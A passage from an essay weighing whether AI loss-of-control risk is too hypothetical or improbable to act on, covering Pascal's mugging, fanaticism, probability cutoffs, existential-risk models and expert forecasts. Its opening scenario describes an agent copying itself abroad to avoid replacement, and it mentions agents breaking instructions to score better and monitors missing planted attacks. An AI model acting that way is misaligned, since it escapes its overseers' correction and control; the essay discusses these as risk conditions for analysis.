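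Consider again the data-centre agent that copies itself abroad to avoid being replaced, until hospitals and payment firms depend on the copies. The story requires at least five conditions:

| Condition | Evidence that it holds today | Weaker evidence that people might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | Agents spend money or change live systems without a person approving each step | Employees often ask chatbots for advice |
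| Access to systems | Security audits find agents with permissions that would let them rent servers and copy their own files | Agents can read web pages |
| Mismatched goals | Agents doing realistic work break clear instructions to get a better score | An agent misbehaves after a researcher tells it to |
| Weak oversight | Staff plant harmful actions as a drill, and the monitors miss them | The monitors raise few alarms |
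| Competitive pressure | Companies drop human approval because their rivals have done so | Executives talk about a race |

The right-hand column is there because each condition is easy to overstate or misread. For example, if a monitor raises few alarms, it might be failing or the agents might be behaving well, and only a drill can show which.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics that would help track how much authority people have delegated to AI, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. They also suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, though this can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about access and oversight, but only at one company.

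Even if all five conditions held, the story would come true only if the agent could also hide its copies for weeks and people were unable or unwilling to accept the losses from shutting them down. A realistic test can give some idea of how well the agent can hide its copies, but it is much harder to find out beforehand what losses people would accept in an emergency.

Bareis and colleagues, who consider most catastrophic scenarios too speculative to be a policy priority, recommend a similar exercise. They want analysts to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society, including who owns it, what infrastructure it needs and how governments regulate it. So people who disagree about the catastrophe could still agree on what to measure.

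### Whether the label changes how people think

Calling a scenario distant and hypothetical might discourage people from looking for these conditions. According to construal-level theory, which is influential in social psychology, people think more abstractly about things that seem far away in time or space, unlikely, or remote from themselves. A guest might think about celebrating the couple's love a year before a friend's wedding, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before. If the theory is right, people who hear that loss of control is "far-future and unlikely" may think about the fate of humanity and overlook details such as who holds a password.

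Early experiments found that psychological distance had large effects on how abstractly people think, but Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, mostly failed to reproduce them. Researchers at 78 laboratories asked 11,775 people to choose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door could be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. In the original 1998 study, people who imagined actions in the distant future gave answers 0.92 standard deviations more abstract than people who imagined them soon. In the new study the difference was 0.08, or about a third of one answer on a 19-item questionnaire. Making events seem unlikely had an effect of 0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

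Supporters of the theory dispute this result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary, objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, and that some of the translations and instructions were poor. Its reanalysis and new experiment both found an effect of distance in time. Inattention alone probably can't explain the failure, because Calderon and colleagues got almost the same estimate for distance in time after excluding people who failed a comprehension check. In a separate project, reported in SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), researchers repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

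People can also think about something abstractly without neglecting it, so research on climate messages is more directly relevant. In 2024 a team led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu reported testing 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used recent disasters in each participant's own country to make climate change seem closer. It strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3 percent. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting.

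So little evidence supports the idea that the words "distant" and "hypothetical" by themselves stop people from thinking concretely. But such labels could still do harm if an official files a risk under "long-term" and decides not to collect data on it this year, because then nobody would find out whether the conditions hold.

### From present trends to an extreme outcome

The main objection to this position is that present trends may justify concern only about those trends. A person can want to fix social media feeds, limit corporate lobbying and restrict what AI agents can access without thinking humanity any more likely than before to lose control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending heavily on AI doesn't necessarily lead to either.

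In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios extend current trends as though nobody would react. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing feedback that makes matters worse while leaving out protest, political conflict and changes of mind that could slow or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

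This is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and organise against it. They answer that governments could use AI to predict and shut down protests, and that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics. These are reasons resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. Jedlička doesn't predict a better outcome either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

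How much a present observation should change someone's estimate depends on how strongly they expected it. Suppose a person thought there was a 50 percent chance that the five conditions would hold by now, and gave permanent loss of control a 2 percent chance if they did and no chance if they didn't. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, and it rises to 2 percent when they learn that the conditions hold. Someone who was already 95 percent sure of the conditions moves only from 1.9 to 2 percent. In both cases the 2 percent is a judgment about whether people could recover control, and observing the five conditions does little to support it.

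The objection is therefore right that present trends can't establish a high probability of catastrophe. But they can undermine some reasons for dismissing the scenario as hypothetical. Many people dismiss it because they think nobody would give an AI system so much authority, or that engineers would notice misbehaviour at once. If companies do hand over that authority, or their monitors do miss planted attacks, these people have lost that reason for confidence and should raise their estimates of the risk.

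The same precaution can often deal with both the present problem and the extreme one. The $10 billion research programme in the earlier example was worth its cost if the risk of extinction was at least 1 in 8,000. If it also prevented $6 billion of fraud and security breaches, only $4 billion of the cost would depend on the risk of extinction, and the threshold would fall to 1 in 20,000. Present benefits worth more than $10 billion would justify the programme even if the catastrophe were impossible. This argument supports better monitoring and tighter permissions, which are useful against ordinary failures. Its support for halting AI development is much weaker, because the extreme outcome would still have to justify most of the cost of a halt.

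## Whether a probability can be too small to matter

Price answered the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He didn't need to settle what people should do when a probability is tiny, or whether other arguments about AI depend on tiny probabilities.

Many people are willing to choose by expected value when the odds are moderate. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but on average it saves ten. The average is still ten if the chance shrinks to 1 in a quadrillion and the number of lives grows in proportion, but far fewer people would then choose the gamble.

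### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring him 100 livres the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep his word. The mugger then raises his offer to 20,000 livres. Pascal refuses again because he thinks the man is much less likely to produce that sum than 100 livres.

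The mugger now says that he has magic powers and can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger would keep any promise he made, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so the expected gain from paying is:

10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

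Pascal can find no flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

Pascal has to pay because he values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000 and sets no limit on how much value more days can add. Whatever probability *p* he names, the mugger can promise more than 1/*p* days. He could refuse only if he named a probability of zero, and he can't honestly claim to be that certain.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to Pascal's reason for refusing the 20,000 livres, so Pascal could have used it again. If Pascal's confidence in a promise falls faster than the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Pascal's mistake was to name a single probability for every promise, however generous, before he had heard the number. This is a good reply, but it works only if his confidence keeps falling fast enough for any number the mugger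 names. Adding nine zeros makes a promise a billion times larger, but it doesn't obviously make it a billion times less credible.

Another reply is that refusing the mugger might bring an equally large reward, perhaps from a being who approves of refusal. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out. This reply works against a stranger who offers no evidence, but it is much weaker when the evidence favours one possibility over the other.

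### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative to expected value that Pascal might adopt has its own problem. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. But the chance that it works is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

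Each trade looks like an improvement, but the whole series looks like a disaster. There are three ways to respond:

- Be reckless and accept every trade, which means giving up a sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something large enough. This is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that even the tiniest chance of a good outcome can outweigh any sure good, provided the outcome is good enough.
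- Be timid and refuse at least one trade, even if the devil makes the prize as large as he likes.
- Give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

People usually justify timidity by saying there is a limit to how good things can get. Suppose 10 billion (10¹⁰) happy years would bring someone very close to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine offering this person two bets on a coin toss. In the first, heads gives 10¹⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. A timid person may have to choose the first bet, giving up a vastly longer life on heads to avoid one more second of misery on tails.

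Recklessness also has strange implications. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite reward is at least as attractive. A reckless person would therefore give up any finite good for the slightest chance of living happily forever. Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible, but they are not inclined to reject transitivity.

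### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness. He imagines someone with $2,000 to give away. They can pay for bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund research on computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that he intuitively favors the bed nets, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

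Wilkinson's main arguments don't assume that expected value theory is correct. One of them begins with someone who rejects fanaticism and thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Wilkinson asks whether this person would say the same if the sure good were smaller, such as saving one life.

The first is that a long shot at a large enough prize beats saving one life for certain, but loses when both prizes are multiplied by 1,000. The odds and the ratio between the prizes haven't changed. Wilkinson thinks the thousandth life matters as much as the first, so the ranking shouldn't change either.

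The second is that the long shot is never better than a sure good, however small that good is. Then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson considers this absurd too.

He also argues that people who reject fanaticism can make choices they know they would reverse. Suppose someone judges options by the total value of everything that ever happens, and is unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, adding that unknown past value to both options makes the long shot better overall. Yet the person knows they would stop judging the long shot better if archaeologists discovered how well those people lived, whatever the answer was. The argument requires a probability distribution in which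 extremely good and extremely bad pasts are unusually likely, and Wilkinson acknowledges that people may know too much about ancient history for their uncertainty to take that form.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws the opposite lesson from such puzzles. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people can reasonably set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they did for almost all of history. This avoids having to choose among the three options, but it doesn't explain how to recognise when decision theory has failed, so someone who wanted to ignore an inconvenient risk could always claim that it had. Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences. Readers who would rather accept them than give up a billion lives for odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ have not made a logical mistake.

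### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. According to Wilkinson, part of Monton's argument is that people live only once. A gamble that pays off once in a quadrillion tries is a good policy for someone who can repeat it quadrillions of times, but nobody can. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on countless decisions by different people, so gambles can average out across them. But this holds only if the gambles are independent, and a million people who bet on the same doubtful theory will all win or all lose.

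Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, gives a different reason. People have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so any usable rule must let them treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson objects that this rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore any probability below some small threshold, a little imprecision would let them ignore anything below twice that threshold, then three times, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a cutoff that varies with the choice, but such a cutoff doesn't always rule out fanaticism.

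A more practical problem is that people can divide a risk into parts that each fall below the cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his cutoff at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die in the next 24 hours, which he thought such men ignored. But a man who ignores this chance every day for a year has ignored a chance of about 3.5 percent, which is high enough that he should make a will.

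AI companies could slice risk by model. Suppose they release 1,000 powerful models over the coming decades, and each release has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a permanent loss of control. Every release is below Buffon's cutoff, so every company could ignore the danger. The chance that at least one release causes the catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

That is nearly 500 times the cutoff. The obvious fix is to add the slices together before applying the cutoff, but the cutoff doesn't determine which slices to add. A company that releases 20 of the models might add up only its own, which gives about 1 in 1,000, while a regulator might add up all 1,000 models.

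Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that once people exclude a possibility, they are indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one. In the example, no company would have a reason to halve its 1 in 20,000 chance, even though the total would fall from 4.9 to about 2.5 percent if they all did.

Even within a single choice, a likely outcome can be divided into versions that are each too unlikely to count. Ten happy years, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways. Beckstead and Thomas deal with this by grouping outcomes according to how good they are and giving almost no weight to the most extreme ones at either end. But then creating 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability just below the cutoff is no better than creating a single life at a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of a cutoff leads either to verdicts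 much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends the practice by appealing to the limits of what people can know. This approach seems more promising, because nobody can tell whether the mugger's chance is 1 in 10¹⁶ or a thousand times less. A rough rule against acting on such numbers is sensible even if it doesn't mark the exact point where a possibility stops mattering. But this argument doesn't justify a company in ignoring a 1 in 20,000 chance that its own engineers have good reason to believe.

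### Large stakes do not make a probability tiny

Pascal's wager is the argument that people should try to believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything they would give up. In a 2009 post called "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy", Yudkowsky complained that people now compare any argument about a very large payoff to this wager, without checking the probability. The wager is a bad argument because the probability is tiny and other gods might offer opposite bets, not because the payoff is large. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, yet hardly anyone would dismiss a treaty to prevent one as a Pascal's mugging.

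In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI. Even if that estimate were a million times too high, it would still be 500 million times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise. A critic can argue that the chance of losing control of AI is as small as Pascal's figure, but has to give reasons that concern AI, and the number of people who might die isn't such a reason.

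### The chance of making a difference

A critic might object that even if the catastrophe is likely, any one researcher or donor might have less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on such causes is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, which nobody regards as a Pascal's mugging. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The vote's expected benefit is $30 billion divided by 10 million, or $3,000. Many people think that is worth an hour of their time, though their vote will almost certainly not change the result.

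The comparison works only if the probabilities are small for the same reason. One voter is unlikely to change the result because there are so many other voters, but millions of them could easily change it by staying at home. Pascal's chance of a reward is small because the mugger's story is almost certainly false, and it would be no more likely to be true if a million other people handed over their wallets. So it helps to ask how likely the whole effort is to succeed before asking about one person's share of it.

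Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that 100,000 people working on safety would prevent one that would otherwise happen. Together they have a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the average worker's share of that is 1 in 50 million. This is smaller than the voter's chance, but it is small for the same reason, which is that each person is one of many contributing to the result. A single law that removed 1 percent of the risk would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. But if the catastrophe had only a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of happening, the chance of preventing it could be no higher than that, however many people worked on it, and the objection would succeed.

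Dividing a group's effect equally among its members can still be misleading. The hundred-thousandth researcher probably adds less than the average one, and some work might make matters worse. This reasoning also shouldn't be applied to arbitrarily small probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour has a stranger in a pub ask a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger appeals only to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's whole future. The best reply is probably that refusing is about as likely to help. A safety researcher, unlike the stranger, can answer that reply with evidence that the work tends to reduce the risk.

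### Counting future people

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue that in many situations the most important thing about an action is its effect on the long-run future. They suppose a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If £1 billion of grants reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, they would save a billion of those lives on average, or 10,000 lives per £10,000 donated. The authors estimate that the best charities helping people now save about four lives per £10,000.

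The donor's £10,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. For the donation to lead to a billion more years of human life, humanity must also survive that long, which lowers the probability to 1 in 10 trillion. That is much closer to the mugger's odds than to the voter's. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the £10,000 saves 0.8 lives on average and the other charities are a better choice, so on these figures the case for donating depends on a tiny chance of a very long future.

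Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. The system would cost $400 per life saved if future people are included. Among people alive today, it would save 4,000 lives on average, at $5 million each. US regulators often value a life at more than that, so a very small reduction in risk can be worth paying for even without giving any weight to the distant future.

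### Thorstad's model of existential risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the future may be worth less than such calculations suggest, especially if the danger is high. He keeps expected value and gives future people full weight. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the value *v*, and each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is (1 − *r*), the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

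*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity does survive it, the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. So the gain is:

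*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

In Thorstad's model, the value of cutting a century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20 to 10 percent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, and even removing it completely for a century is worth only one century of human life. In the threshold calculation, a higher risk made a precaution more valuable because the loss was fixed at 8 billion lives. In his model, a higher risk also means that humanity probably wouldn't have lasted much longer anyway, so there is less to lose, and the two effects cancel exactly.

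Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If centuries improve steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain becomes *f* × *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20 percent, a 10 percent cut is then worth half a century, compared with a tenth of a century in the original model. In the original model, making the same cut in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

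The gain can become very large if the risk is high now but soon falls, an idea that the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by 10 percent when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
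|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Surviving this century achieves little if 49 equally dangerous centuries follow, because the chance of surviving all 49 is about 1 in 56,000.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough and fast enough. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. But his model assumes that consumption causes the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but it would probably not protect against engineered diseases or hostile AI any time soon.

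He leaves out the possibility that matters most for AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by giving one authority the power to manage other risks. People who expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make it much safer assume something like the first column of the table. This is a large assumption, and in a world safe enough to satisfy it, people might also have handed over most of their control.

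Even a small chance that the risk will fall can greatly raise the expected value of reducing it now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the danger will last two centuries and then drop to one in a million per century. If that happened, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 16,000 centuries. Multiplying by 1 in 1,000 gives about 16 centuries, over a hundred times the simple model's answer. So preventing extinction can still have huge value despite Thorstad's argument, but that value may then depend on a small chance of an extraordinarily safe future, and someone who rejects fanaticism should be wary of that.

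Thorstad doesn't conclude that people should ignore existential risk. A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still enormous, and he allows that some precautions may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

### Which arguments depend on tiny probabilities

An argument for paying attention to these scenarios now is open to the charge of Pascal's mugging if it works only by multiplying a very small probability by the value of a very large future. One way to check is to count only people alive today and estimate how likely the whole effort to prevent loss of control is to succeed.

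The $10 billion research programme passes this test. Its threshold was a 1 in 8,000 risk of extinction, calculated without counting future generations. At that threshold, the programme has a 1 in 800,000 chance of preventing extinction, slightly better than the odds for the asteroid system. Price's argument also passes, provided the risk is somewhere near the levels that worried researchers give. The argument for starting early concerns how long the work takes, so it adds no tiny probability of its own. Tighter permissions for AI agents can be worthwhile even if there is no chance of extinction, provided they prevent enough ordinary damage.

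On Greaves and colleagues' figures, the case for the £10,000 donation fails the test. The claim that any chance of extinction above zero justifies stopping AI development also fails, because it would apply even if the chance were as small as the mugger's. A risk of several percent, together with good evidence that a halt would work, could still justify a halt. Anyone who calls that case a mugging has to show that the risk is far smaller or that a halt would do little to reduce it.

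## Whether anyone can estimate the probability or the date

The threshold for the $10 billion research programme is useful only if people can say whether the risk is above or below 1 in 8,000. Similarly, knowing a precaution's lead time helps only if people can estimate when the precaution will be needed. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AI or when it might happen, so people rely on surveys, forecasting tournaments and personal estimates, some of which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

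### Surveys of researchers on dates

The longest-running evidence on dates comes from AI Impacts, the group that ran the 2016 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two further rounds, from the summer of 2022 and October 2023. As in 2016, researchers who had published at leading venues estimated when machines would outdo people at every task. Others made the same estimate for every occupation. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached 50 percent:

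| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The estimated date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but researchers from the added venues gave similar answers, so the larger pool probably doesn't explain the change. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and none seem to have appeared since.

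Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the table's 2023 forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When researchers named the year in which the chance of machines doing all tasks would reach 50 percent, the combined answer was 17 years away, or about 2040. When researchers from the same population gave probabilities for fixed years instead, it was 34 years away, or about 2057. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning such answers into a single curve takes several judgment calls.

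### How forecasts of the date have moved

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the average estimate of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. One Metaculus question concerns "weakly general" AI, a single system that can, for example, pass a maths exam and explore every room of a difficult video game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast was 2050 in early 2020, later moved to October 2042, and moved to January 2026 about a year after that. The last change went too far, and the estimate later slipped to October 2027, according to the question's own page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which concerns a more demanding kind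 of general AI, showed a median of July 2032 in 2025, with half of the probability between late 2027 and the end of 2041.

In April 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines had changed in *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, she recalls, people with short timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin. People with long timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. By 2025, many people who defended long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. This may describe people close to the industry better than scientists in general. One reader replied that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI would soon replace them.

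More careful panels still give later dates than Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039, so a headline of "AGI by 2050" would overstate what the experts expected.

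A single date also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for very short timelines. In the forecast that Ord cites, 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at almost all mental work. But Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then, and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2050.

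Forecasters have a better record over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. The 2026 panel was too cautious about how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success. Its experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Neither result is much help in judging forecasts for 2050, because nobody knows what score on any test would amount to AGI.

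### Estimates of catastrophe

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who helped write up the results, describes how 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts, made forecasts and debated them in four stages. The table compares their answers with those from the 2023 survey and from the institute's panel in May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports:

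| Who | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Existential risk specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | People's inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
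| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

The two answers from 2023 can't both be right. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers, chosen at random, answered each version of the question, and the wording seems to have doubled the median.

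Medians also don't show how far some answers are from the middle. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean on the broader 2023 question was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90 percent of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered zero.

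Critics have objected to the survey's 5 percent figure, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI might have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that activists didn't dominate the sample, but it also means that many answers came from people who had given the question little thought.

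People may also pick small percentages without meaning them exactly. In one experiment, members of the public put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts doubts that the survey has this problem, since a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 percent than 5.

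The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The panel experts gave at most a 1 percent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. The estimates probably differ mostly because of how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

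Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differed by a factor of eight in 2022, and discussion has done little to narrow such gaps. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group's estimate changed much after weeks of structured debate.

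Neither group has clearly earned more trust. Superforecasters have the best records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, while the experts know the technology better. The 2022 tournament included one early test, on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, and it happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more so, but someone who misjudges the speed may still be right about the danger. In the researcher surveys, the average chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023, even as the expected dates moved closer.

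### The public warnings of 2026

In September 2026 estimates like these became front-page news. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Korea Times reports that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put it at more than 10 percent but added that the company was "trying its best". The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within a week. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's of an up to 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

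In November Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported, but he didn't give a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an older figure of 46 percent for him, in a table that runs from LeCun's "less than 0.01 percent" to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The table gives single numbers under the heading "doom", so it doesn't show differences in what was estimated. Christiano's 46 percent, from 2023, was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

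These warnings deserve more weight than the average opinion, because the people who gave them have worked on systems that outsiders can't inspect, and Coxon also gave up his job. But alarmed employees are more likely to speak publicly than calm ones, and none of these people has a record of accurately forecasting such events. Experts as a whole remained divided. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared before the summer's break-ins. According to The Korea Times, it found early signs of relevant capabilities in AI systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

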